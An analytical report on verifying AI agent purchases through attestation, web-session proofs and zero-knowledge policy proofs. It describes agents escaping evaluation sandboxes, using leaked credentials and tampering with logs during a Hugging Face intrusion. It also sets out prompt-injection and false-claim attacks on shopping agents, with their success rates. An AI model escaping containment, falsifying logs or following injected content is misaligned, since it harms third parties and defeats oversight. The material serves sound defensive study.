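TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) combines these pieces in one signed file. The security vendor OPAQUE originated it and contributed it to the Linux Foundation on 25 August 2026. The Linux Foundation credits AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII with developing it together. AMD and Intel make the chips that the evidence depends on, and Microsoft rents out machines that contain them.

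According to *TRACE v0.1*, the project's description of its draft specification, a record brings together the following:

| Part of the record | What it would contain for Alder's agent | Existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An identifier for the running service | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights (the model's internal parameters) | Two formats for listing software components |
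| Runtime | The type of chip and the measurement | EAT, which is also the envelope for the whole record |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether the engine enforces them | None listed |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | None listed |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the agent's tool calls and their number | MCP and A2A, protocols that agents use to call tools and each other |
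| Build provenance | Where the program came from and who built it | SLSA |
| Appraisal | The verifier's result | EAR |
| Transparency | The address of the record's entry in a public append-only log | SCITT |

The record also contains a key, not shown in the table, that the agent can use to prove the record belongs to it. The policy line would have helped on Tuesday. Many policy engines can run in a mode that logs violations without blocking them, and the sample record has a field for the mode, set to "enforce".

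The chip itself measures only the program, so the project's statement that each field is independently verifiable without a call back to the issuer needs some qualification. The policy hash, the data label and the count of tool calls come from the program, and the verifier accepts them because it recognises the program. If the program miscounts, the chip will not detect the error. Birch also learns nothing from a hash of the rules unless Alder discloses the rules or somebody Birch trusts has approved that hash. The sample record gives a hash for the weights of a Claude model, which Anthropic doesn't release, so in practice the hash would have to come from Anthropic or a company that hosts the model.

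The sample record also has mismatched dates. Its issue time, converted from the computer's count of seconds, is 23 June 2025, but the address of its log entry is dated 23 June 2026. The mistake is harmless in an illustration, but a record with the same mistake could have a valid signature, so a verifier has to check that the fields agree with each other.

The TRACE project calls version 0.1 a developer preview and warns of incompatible changes before version 1.0. TRACE supports server processors from Intel and AMD and one line of Nvidia graphics processors, and the project plans wider support for graphics processors in version 0.2. TRACE also builds on a format for the verifier's result that was still an unfinished Internet-Draft in May 2026, as *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Hardjono, Fossati and Scarlata, 2026) shows. Infosecurity Magazine reports nearly 135,000 downloads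 of the reference library in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so this figure is a poor measure of how many companies use it.

It is also unclear who will do the technical work. TII announced that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host it. Infosecurity Magazine had reported the same but then issued a correction, because the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. In June the project had been aiming for a different host, the Agentic AI Foundation. This matters to Birch because whoever runs the project will influence which records count as valid.

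The project acknowledges several limits. Mboizi (2026) explains in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a record can verify that a workload ran under stated conditions but not that its decisions were correct, safe or lawful. A TRACE record for the unwanted drill bits would therefore still be valid. TRACE also doesn't protect the hardware against attacks that infer secrets from its physical behaviour, and it doesn't record the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers).

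### Transcripts of web sessions

Most agents today, including Alder's, query a model run by someone else over the internet. *Proofs of Autonomy* (Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and Martinovic, 2025) proposes collecting the evidence from those web sessions, which doesn't require special hardware at the model provider. An unchangeable Agent Card specifies the agent's configuration, its capabilities and the kinds of proof it accepts. Each action comes with a record showing that it followed from that configuration.

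An ordinary record of a web session can't serve as evidence, because the operator and the model provider share the keys that protect the session, and either could fabricate a message that looks genuine. In a Web Proof, the operator splits its side of the connection with a notary, so that neither can complete the session alone. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without seeing its contents. The operator can then reveal selected parts, such as the model's answer, and keep its password for the service hidden. Birch would check the notary's signature and confirm that the operator built the question with the declared code and that the order matches the model's answer.

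Grigor and colleagues tried this with a cryptocurrency trading agent and reported less than two seconds of overhead per interaction after the initial setup. They and Simon Birnbach published a fuller test in *VET Your Agent* in December 2025. Their agent, VeriTrade, fetches prices and betting odds, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision and trades on a decentralised exchange. They used Web Proofs for the model and a faster method for the public market data, in which protected hardware relays and signs the messages. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs. Using the relay for the model as well reduced this to 4.2 seconds, but the relay then handles the operator's prompts and passwords in readable form.

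Long conversations are slower because the agent resends the whole history with every message. A direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds, while a notarised first message took about 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6. The abstract of *VET Your Agent* describes the overhead as typically under three times a direct call, but by the 32nd message four of the five models tested exceeded that. A few seconds hardly matter for an agent that orders drill bits. These figures measure only delay, and the trading test did not include attempts to cheat the system. Its security depends on a mathematical argument and on the honesty of the notary and the model provider.

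| | Hardware attestation | Web Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence covers | The program on the operator's machine and what it records | Messages between the operator and an outside service |
| What the model provider must change | How it serves the model, if the evidence is to cover the model | Nothing |
| Whom Birch has to trust | The chip's maker and whoever lists the expected values | The notary and the outside service |
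| Slowdown according to *VET Your Agent* | Up to about 30% for a model on protected hardware | 16% to 77% for a first message, and 1.9 to 7.9 times a direct call by the 32nd |

Web Proofs show what the provider's server sent, not which model produced it. If the provider swapped in a cheaper model under the same name, the transcripts would still be genuine.

The "autonomy" in the title is also close to the opposite of what Alder wants. The proposal is for agents that manage a community's money or settle disputes, where people fear that whoever hosts the agent will interfere, so a good result is evidence that no human intervened. Alder wants to know that a human can intervene, and an agent that nobody could override or switch off might still produce flawless proofs of autonomy. If the head of purchasing corrects the quantity in a bad order by hand, the order no longer matches the model's answer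 and fails the check. Alder could write her role into the Agent Card so that her signed changes count as part of the configuration, but someone has to design for that.

The evidence doesn't fully exclude interference either. *VET Your Agent* claims to authenticate an agent's outputs and leaves independence from the host as future work, partly because the host can choose which outputs to show. Suppose Cedar secretly pays the operator a commission, and the model recommends Cedar one time in five. The operator asks ten times and submits only an answer that favours Cedar. The chance of getting at least one is

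1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%,

and the transcript it submits is real. A log of every question would expose this, if the operator had no way to ask questions outside it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OPAQUE cites the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face as an argument for TRACE. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the company says that documented policies and sandbox configurations "do not, by themselves, prove which controls remained in force". The reports on the incident are detailed enough to test how much attested records would have helped.

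To measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, OpenAI ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated environments) with some safeguards deliberately off. Agents exploited a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages and reached the internet through it. They then used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

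Attested records would have confirmed which models ran, which safeguards were off and which network rules applied. But by OpenAI's account, its network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got around them through the package service. The main problem was not that the loaded rules differed from the documented ones, and a TRACE record for that agent could have accurately listed the approved policy, in enforcing mode, during the intrusion. OPAQUE is right that a policy document doesn't prove what was in force, but such a record wouldn't show whether the policy was adequate.

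Hardware evidence would have helped Hugging Face little during the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own logs and from others it recovered. These ordinary records showed much of what the agents did, but they did not name the company behind them. An attested identity would have named the company only if the agents had presented one, and they were using other people's credentials.

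The outside investigators would have benefited most clearly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) comes from two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report traces the agents' unauthorised messages to each other back to May. If OpenAI had been entering its records in an outside log since the spring, the investigators could have checked that the files they received were unaltered. They could also have seen how many records existed for May and June, even without permission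 to read them.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to cheat on the test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. A receipt from a separate component, beyond the agents' reach, would have given investigators something to compare such a transcript with.

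Attested records would have answered only some of METR's questions. After the incident, METR called for investigations to establish which models took part and which safeguards were active, and TRACE records both. METR also wants to know how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people and whether training had reinforced the behaviour (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). To answer those questions, investigators need the models' reasoning and access to the developer's training records.

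Better records probably would not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI had warnings and misjudged them, and signing the alerts would not have made them harder to misjudge. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated linked the activity, including the agents' improvised message board, to the evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the package service offline and closed the flaws it had found, but it resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

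Attestation can prevent harm when access depends on it. Birch could configure its stock system to refuse any connection that doesn't come with a fresh report from an approved program, so a stranger with only a stolen password couldn't connect. This is practical for a supplier with a few dozen business customers. But Hugging Face serves the public, many of whom connect from laptops that can't produce such reports. As long as it accepts ordinary credentials from them, an agent that has found some can use them to connect without a report.

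## The case for zero-knowledge proofs that a policy was met

With hardware evidence, Birch still has to trust a chip maker and whoever lists the approved programs. Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs think Birch can avoid trusting either. In their scheme, Alder's agent attaches to each order a mathematical proof that the order satisfies an agreed policy. Birch checks the proof on its own computer and learns almost nothing about the private figures behind it.

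o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* states the position clearly, though the company is building such a system itself. It considers it a dead end to try to prove that an agent made a good decision, because nobody can prove a judgment call. But an enforcement point can check each action against a policy that a human approved in advance, and can prove that it did so correctly. In the company's example, a fund runs a trading agent for an investor, who wants to know whether every trade kept to the agreed limits. The fund won't show its positions, because the investor also backs three of its competitors.

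Alder has a milder version of this problem. If Birch knows that the agent can spend 12,000 euros per order, it may start quoting prices closer to 12,000.

### Proving that an order is within a secret limit

Suppose Alder removes the 12,000 euro limit from the credential that Birch sees, and the agent orders 9,400 euros of goods. The policy first has to be a condition that is either true or false, in this case *a* ≤ *L*, where *a* is the order amount and *L* is the limit.

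Proof systems work with equations, so software has to translate the inequality. The equations are over a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some large prime *p*. Results outside that range wrap round, like the hours on a clock. To show that *L* − *a* is not negative, the agent's software writes it with a fixed number of binary digits, say 20:

*L* − *a* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 2¹⁹*b*₁₉.

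Another equation for each digit, *b*ᵢ × (*b*ᵢ − 1) = 0, forces it to be 0 or 1. For the order of 9,400 euros, the difference is 2,600, which is 2,048 + 512 + 32 + 8, so four digits are 1 and the other sixteen are 0. An order of 12,500 euros gives −500, which wraps round to *p* − 500. With a typical choice of *p*, that number has 77 decimal digits, while 20 binary digits can't express a number above 1,048,575. No choice of digits satisfies the equations, so there is no solution to prove knowledge of.

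Alder also has to fix the limit in advance, or the operator could prove that 12,500 euros are within a limit it has just made up. The head of purchasing therefore picks a long random number *r* and computes a commitment,

*C* = Hash(*L*, *r*).

She puts *C* in the delegation credential in place of the 12,000 and signs the credential. The random number keeps Birch from guessing the limit from its hash. The equations now also include the hash calculation, so the limit in the proof has to be the one she signed. The operator's software needs *L* and *r* to make the proof, so the limit is secret from Birch but not from the operator.

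To generate the proof, the software combines all the equations into a single claim that two polynomials are identical. If even one equation fails, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials can agree at no more points than their degree. With a few hundred equations and a 77-digit prime, a random point will practically never be one of them. It is therefore enough to compare the polynomials at one random point that the prover could not predict. The software also mixes in random values so the proof looks the same whatever the limit is.

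Birch runs Verify(*a*, *C*, *proof*) and gets "valid" or "invalid". If the proof is valid, Birch learns that the limit is at least 9,400 and, because there are only 20 binary digits, at most about 1.06 million. If Birch later quotes 12,500 for a delivery and the order arrives only after a person at Alder has stepped in, it can guess that the limit is below 12,500. Regular trading partners will gradually learn more about the limit in this way.

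Alder could also hide its limit without a zero-knowledge proof by having its own software check and sign each order. Birch would then need only the signature. The proof is more useful when the operator runs the checks, because the head of purchasing signs the limit once and Birch doesn't have to trust the operator about each order. o1Labs itself recommends such proofs when someone who doesn't trust the operator needs convincing, the inputs are sensitive, and agents delegate work to other agents. It calls them overkill when only one of these conditions holds.

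### Tying the proof to one order

The proof shows only that Alder's limit is at least 9,400 euros, so someone could copy it and attach it to a different order for the same amount. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) define what else a proof should cover. They work at two Spanish universities and declare no commercial interest.

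Their model is a relation *R*(*x*, *w*) that equals 1 if a request is authorised and 0 if it isn't. The public part is

*x* = (*agent's identifier*, *hash of request*, *hash of context*, *policy version*, *nonce*, *time*).

The private part, *w*, contains the agent's secret key and a random number that goes with it, the full request and context, and attributes such as Alder's limit. The context is anything else that could affect whether the policy allows the request, such as the risk level or the session state. *R*(*x*, *w*) equals 1 only if the key matches the identifier, the request and context match their hashes, and the policy allows this request in this context. Birch separately checks that the time is acceptable and the nonce is new.

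The paper lists five security properties that such a scheme should have. It uses "principal" to mean the agent itself, not a company like Alder.

| Property | What it rules out | In the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation soundness | An accepted proof for a request that breaks the policy | Partial |
| Principal binding | Using one agent's proof for another agent | Implemented |
| Request binding | Moving a proof to a different request | Implemented for a whole plan of actions |
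| Policy binding | Presenting a proof made under one version of the policy as proof under another | Partial: the policy is built in and has no version number |
| Replay resistance | Using the same proof twice | Implemented in the gateway that receives the proof |

The prototype uses Groth16, a proof system from 2016 with very short proofs. The prototype's policy and bindings are expressed as 531 equations. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, working out the private values took 62 milliseconds on average, generating the proof took 352 and verifying it took 309. Each proof was 805 bytes. These times include restarting the program for each step, so a server that kept it running would probably be much faster. Even at this speed, Alder's 60 orders a day would need about 25 seconds of computing.

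However, the low number of equations suggests that the proof may not be bound to the request. The paper describes the SHA-256 hash of the plan as one of the proof's constraints, but computing SHA-256 inside a proof usually takes more than 20,000 equations. The prototype presumably hashes the plan outside the proof and passes in the result. The proof would then contain the hash of a plan without showing that this plan is the one that passed the policy.

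The relation also doesn't require the private attributes to match anything Alder has signed, so an agent that can enter its own limit can prove that any order is within that limit. The commitment *C* prevents this in the example with the secret limit. The model could prevent it too if every policy included a check of Alder's signature or commitment.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that their arguments for the security properties are sketches, that they have yet to give a full derivation from standard cryptographic assumptions, and that nobody independent has audited the equations. They also acknowledge that the prototype leaves out the context, and that the model covers only one agent and one gateway, so it can't yet show that a sub-agent's authority is no wider than the agent's.

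They add that a valid proof does not show that the software then carries out the same request. This is less of a risk for Birch than for most, because Birch can hash the order it received and ship exactly that order. The risk is greater when a gateway approves a plan and the agent then acts on other systems by itself.

Groth16 also requires some trust. The people who set it up choose the random point in advance, publish it only in disguised form and then destroy the original. Anyone who keeps the original can forge proofs, so if the operator ran the setup alone, Birch would have to trust the operator again. If several parties run the setup jointly, it is safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share, so Birch or Alder would benefit from taking part. STARKs, another family of proofs, need no such setup, but the proofs are larger.

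### Certificates of validity

Alder's limit is a very simple rule. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, describes a general way to translate logical rules into algebra. Each condition becomes a quantity that is 0 if the condition holds and positive if it doesn't. "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)². If two conditions must both hold, their quantities are added, and if either is enough, they are multiplied. Suppose Alder numbers its permitted suppliers 1 to 3. The rule that an order must go to one of them becomes

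(*s* − 1)² × (*s* − 2)² × (*s* − 3)² = 0,

where *s* is the supplier's number. For supplier 4 the left side is 9 × 4 × 1 = 36, so the order fails.

Adding quantities works for ordinary whole numbers because a sum of squares is zero only when every square is zero. In a finite field, nonzero squares can also sum to zero. For instance, 1² + 2² = 5, which is 0 modulo 5. A practical system needs a more careful translation, and Gabbay says he chose his version for ease of explanation.

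The method also handles rules that take several steps. Gabbay's example calculates powers such as 2² in a table, where each column points to the column for the previous step. Alder could prove its daily total in a similar way, with a column for each order that adds the amount to the total so far. If the agent had already spent 5,000 euros with Cedar, the column for the 9,400 euro order would show 14,400, which is within the 20,000 euro limit. The table proves that the addition is right, but not that every order is included.

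The agent would send Birch a certificate containing the proposed action, the public data and the proof. The certificate would also identify the policy, the compiler version and the approved verification key. Birch would reject the order if the proof failed.

This idea descends from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules, for example that it never reads memory belonging to other programs. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. The check is mechanical even when the proof is hard to find.

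Gabbay proposes proving that each action meets the policy, rather than proving that the program always will. This suits AI agents much better, since nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will always obey a spending limit, while it is easy to prove that a single order does. The certificate can also be short and hide private data. But the paper reports no working system or measurements, and Gabbay was still developing a practical version when he wrote it.

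Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also extend proof-carrying code in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, but their scheme discloses the proof only in an audit. In their "proof-carrying output", an AI system returns an answer with a proof that the answer follows from signed inputs under published rules. An independent validator checks the proof, which is written in a formal language such as Rocq's (Rocq is a program for machine-checked mathematics). Before anyone acts on the answer, the company adds to an append-only ledger a commitment to the question, the rules, the answer, the proof, the validator's version and the time. The researchers built working examples that calculate tax, check an autonomous vehicle's compliance and explain recommendations.

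At the time of shipping, this would give Birch less than Gabbay's certificate, because Birch would see only a commitment and would have to rely on the validator. An auditor would get more, because they would see the full proof with the real figures, whereas a zero-knowledge proof reveals only that figures satisfying the rules exist. A tax office that can demand explanations would probably prefer Avni and colleagues' approach, but Birch is unlikely ever to audit Alder over a 9,400 euro order.

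### Proving which model produced the order

These proofs don't depend on how the agent chose its order. The proof about Alder's limit is equally valid whether a language model, a clerk or a hijacker chose the goods. But if Alder is paying the operator for an expensive model, it may also want proof that it isn't getting a cheap one. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. One use is to show that the model in service is the one that outside evaluators tested.

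Proving the model's whole calculation takes far more computation than proving a spending limit. The policy prototype had 531 equations. For a 32-billion-parameter model that processes 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the proof has to cover about 600 billion values, according to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, attribute the extra computation partly to a hardware mismatch: AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to commit to every intermediate value in the calculation. These values often don't fit in the chip's memory, so moving them in and out takes more time.

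Proof times have been falling fast. zkLLM (2024) takes close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) still described systems such as DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for the ordinary way of serving models. DeepProve's best reported speed is 174 tokens per minute, for a model with only 124 million parameters.

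Anthropic announced FlashProve on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It proves about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor, for a model with 400 billion parameters, of which roughly 17 billion are active at a time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times the processor time of running the model normally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model.

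Sable, which Solberg developed at MoonMath.ai, takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

| What is proved | Time to prove | Size of the proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request meets a simple policy (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández) | 0.35 seconds on a desktop processor | 805 bytes | 0.31 seconds |
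| One inference by a 7-billion-parameter model (zkLLM) | 388 seconds | 183 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds |
| 1,024 tokens of a 400-billion-parameter model (FlashProve) | About 9 seconds of processor time per request, in batches of 24 | 18.8 megabytes | 17 seconds |
| 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model (Sable) | 92.5 seconds | 141 megabytes | 19 seconds |

The zkLLM figures in the table come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes checking only a sample of the model's internal values. With this method, commitment takes 6 milliseconds and verification takes 12, but a sample can miss a small change. The FlashProve and Sable figures are the developers' own, though both have published their code.

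Both systems also prove less than a customer might assume. They use a version of the model that works only in whole numbers, because ordinary inference rounds slightly differently on different machines. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, the whole-number version scores within 1.7 percentage points of the original on two standard tests, so the loss of quality may be tolerable. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg recommends them only for models whose parameters are public. FlashProve hides the parameters but handles at most 1,024 tokens. By default, each FlashProve proof covers a single token of the reply, according to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve.

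An agent that reads supplier pages and compares prices might call its model 20 times for one order. If each call involved 4,096 tokens, Sable's proofs would cost about 1.28 dollars and take 31 minutes on one processor. That cost is small for an order of 9,400 euros, and a workshop can often wait half an hour for a confirmation. But the operator would have to serve the whole-number model, and Birch would have to download 2.8 gigabytes. Attestation remains much cheaper for anyone willing to trust the chip.

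### Rules that resist formal statement

Many promises in a supply agreement, such as using "reasonable care" or acting "in the buyer's interest", have no exact formal version, so a formal policy still has the gaps of an incomplete contract. Avni and colleagues limit their scheme to conditions that a computer can always decide, and exclude free-form prose.

Alder can substitute a measurable rule, such as requiring that a price be no more than 5% above the average of the last three orders. Compliance is easy to prove, and the rule would stop some bad purchases. It would not have stopped the unwanted drill bits if Birch sold them at its usual price. It would also block a sensible purchase during a shortage, when a human buyer would pay 10% more to keep the workshop running.

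Mistakes in the formal policy are harder to notice than mistakes in a contract. Suppose the head of purchasing types 120,000 instead of 12,000 before computing the commitment. An order for 90,000 euros would then come with a valid proof. Birch might question a limit of 120,000 for a small workshop if the credential showed it, but Birch can't see the limit.

The translation into equations can go wrong too. Suppose a developer forgets the equation that forces the digit *b*₀ to be 0 or 1. A dishonest operator can then set *b*₀ to −500 and all the other digits to 0. The sum is −500, which is the difference for an order of 12,500 euros, so the forbidden order gets a valid proof. Alder could easily miss this in testing. If it tested orders of 11,999, 12,000 and 12,001 euros, the software would accept the first two and refuse the third, because unmodified software only uses 0 and 1 as digits. Somebody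 has to look for the missing equation, or prove mathematically that the equations allow no other digits.

o1Labs wants a human to approve the compiled policy itself, on the grounds that a plain-language summary would bring back the problem of trust. But the compiled policy is a list of several hundred equations, and the head of purchasing can't read it. She has to rely on an expert or on the compiler, and Gabbay lists how to audit policies and how to verify the compiler among the questions that remain open. A standard spending-limit policy that thousands of companies share would help, because one careful audit could serve all of them. Every clause that Alder adds for itself takes it further from the audited version.

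The proof also depends on the figures that go into it. Suppose Alder allows the agent to order drill bits only when the workshop has fewer than 50. If the operator's software enters 12 when there are 400 on the shelf, the equations hold and the proof is valid. Alder could have its stock system sign the figure and add a few thousand equations to check the signature. The operator could then no longer invent a number, but a miscount in the workshop or a false entry by an authorized user would still produce a valid proof.

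## Does a valid proof show that the agent is doing what its principal wants?

Suppose a manufacturer with too many filters in stock tampers with a maintenance bulletin that Alder's agent reads before it plans orders. The altered bulletin claims that the workshop's machines need a new type of filter. The agent orders 11,000 euros' worth from Birch, which sells the manufacturer's products but had no part in the tampering. The filters fit nothing that Alder owns.

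Like the order for drill bits, this one passes every check of the agent's credential. Suppose also that the digest matches the terms, the hardware attests that the operator was running the approved software with the limits switched on, and the receipt is accurate. Alder still has a pallet of useless filters, even though all of this evidence is true and nobody forged a signature or bypassed a check.

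Advocates of proof of control would say the system worked, because Birch only needed to know that the agent was acting within its authority. Birch wouldn't ask a human purchasing clerk whether the workshop really needed filters. Entrust's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), from a company that sells identity products, calls authorisation the control point for agent risk. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues for letting agents act freely within limits that are "clear, enforceable and provable".

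Sceptics reply that an agent can respect every signed limit and still act against its principal. Aviv and colleagues studied AP2, Google's payment protocol, and concluded that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify who needs the proof. Birch wants to be paid, and proof of the agent's bounded authority is nearly enough for that. Alder wants useful purchases, and proof that its agent stayed within bounds is little evidence that the purchases were useful. The advocates' position is weaker when the relying party can be harmed too. If Birch lets the agent into its stock system, a misled agent with valid permission could reserve goods that Birch's other customers need, so Birch would care a good deal about what the agent had been reading.

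### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to respect the marks, but it may still follow an instruction that appears in the material. Prompt injection exploits this by giving the model text that changes what it does. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the user supplies the text, from indirect injection, where the text arrives in outside content such as a document or another agent's message. The bulletin is an indirect injection.

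Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists protection against it among developers' ongoing work. It refers companies that deploy agents to established controls outside the model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* goes further and assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible.

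The general problem is much older than language models. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates other programs) on a shared computer. It had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user named the billing file, which that user had no permission to change. Because the file was in the system directory, the compiler was able to overwrite it, and the billing records were lost. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that holds authority for one purpose and is led by someone else to use it for another.

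Hardy's remedy was for the user to hand over a permission with the file name. The compiler would then save the debugging output under the user's permission, which doesn't cover the billing file.

This works when an attacker requests something specific that it has no right to. The filter manufacturer supplied a false fact but made no request, so there is no second permission to check. The agent then used Alder's authority for what would have been Alder's business if the fact were true.

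### Misled shopping agents

Debi and colleagues built an AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and always gave it the same request, for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, it ranked products sensibly. When one description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them this clearly contradicted what the user wanted. In ten further trials, a dishonest user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice. This was a small test of a single task, and the user still had to approve the cart before any purchase.

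In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger test on the unmodified sample software for AP2 version 0.2, with 51 fictional customers. They assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant who controlled its product texts, the order of its product listings and the carts it signed, but not the user's request, the wallet or the model. The merchant used the product texts to try to make the agent look up another customer's payment methods, corrupt the cart, or choose a more expensive product from those on display. The first two attacks relied on instructions in the text, while the third used only a false statement, for instance about what was in stock.

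| What the merchant's text corrupted | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup of payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The contents of the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| The choice between products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two rates are probably higher than a merchant would achieve on a first attempt, because the researchers started with success rates of 32% and 14% and rewrote their texts over three rounds against this undefended model. The lookup also returned only a label, such as the type of card and its last four digits, which is much less useful to a thief than a full card number. Google's reward programme accepted that finding as a bug of moderate severity.

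The false statement, the closest match to Alder's bulletin, worked on all seventeen Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. It succeeded in 41.1% of trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but in only 1.2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the merchant, suggest a third product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar one. The attack also worked in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials on two unrelated agent systems, where the agent never made the wrong choice without the added text.

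Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the strongest false statement into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same statement from a web page, it followed the statement in all twelve trials. When the page did not contain the statement, the assistant chose correctly in all twelve. The filter seems to protect against what users paste in but not against what the assistant retrieves, and Alder's agent would retrieve its bulletins.

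### What the signed limits stopped

These attacks left the signatures intact, so any protection had to come from the limits. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the list of permitted payees and the price range empty, while the sample for absent users fills them in. Louck and colleagues took the outcomes of a further experiment with 27 models, in which false claims had corrupted purchases, and ran AP2's own checks on them:

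| Manipulation | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to the attacker | 634 | The payee list stops all of them |
| The price rises above the listed price | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price stops all of them |
| An extra item is hidden in an unchanged total | 597 | The ceiling lets all of them through |
| The agent picks the attacker's more expensive product | 567 | A tight ceiling stops all of them, but a generous budget doesn't |

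This is good evidence that simple limits are worth having, although it comes from recorded outcomes rather than a live test of an unattended agent. Alder's filters belong in the last row. Alder needs a high limit because some of its real orders are large.

The researchers propose further checks. One replaces the lookup of payment methods with a single-use token tied to the logged-in customer, so the agent can't name anyone else's account. This is close to Hardy's remedy. Another compares the signed cart with the products and prices the merchant displayed. In the researchers' tests, these checks blocked the forged lookups and carts without refusing legitimate ones. But the checks rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from false statements about products, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

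For those carts, the researchers would ask the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. The rule caught all 68, as expected for an attack designed to sell more expensive products. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases where the more expensive product was the right one. The other eight requests stated a budget, which counts as permission to spend more under the rule. The rule therefore wouldn't flag Alder's filters, since Alder has already authorised orders of up to 12,000 euros. Even without a budget, it would miss them if they were the cheapest filters of their type, because it only checks for a cheaper product that fits the request, and the bulletin had made up the need for filters.

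Attackers may also influence the limits themselves. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this on their test system. In their example, a user wants a camera for no more than 50 dollars, and a second agent is supposed to raise an alarm if the proposed authorisation exceeds the request. After a routine change to its instructions, this second agent accepts deviations that the context seems to justify. The merchant then claims in its terms that a 50-dollar purchase may need a limit of up to 80 dollars, and its price tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars with no named payee. The shopping agent copies this into the mandate. The user sees the higher ceiling but no warning, and signs. Later the merchant charges 80 dollars for the same camera, which is within the signed limit.

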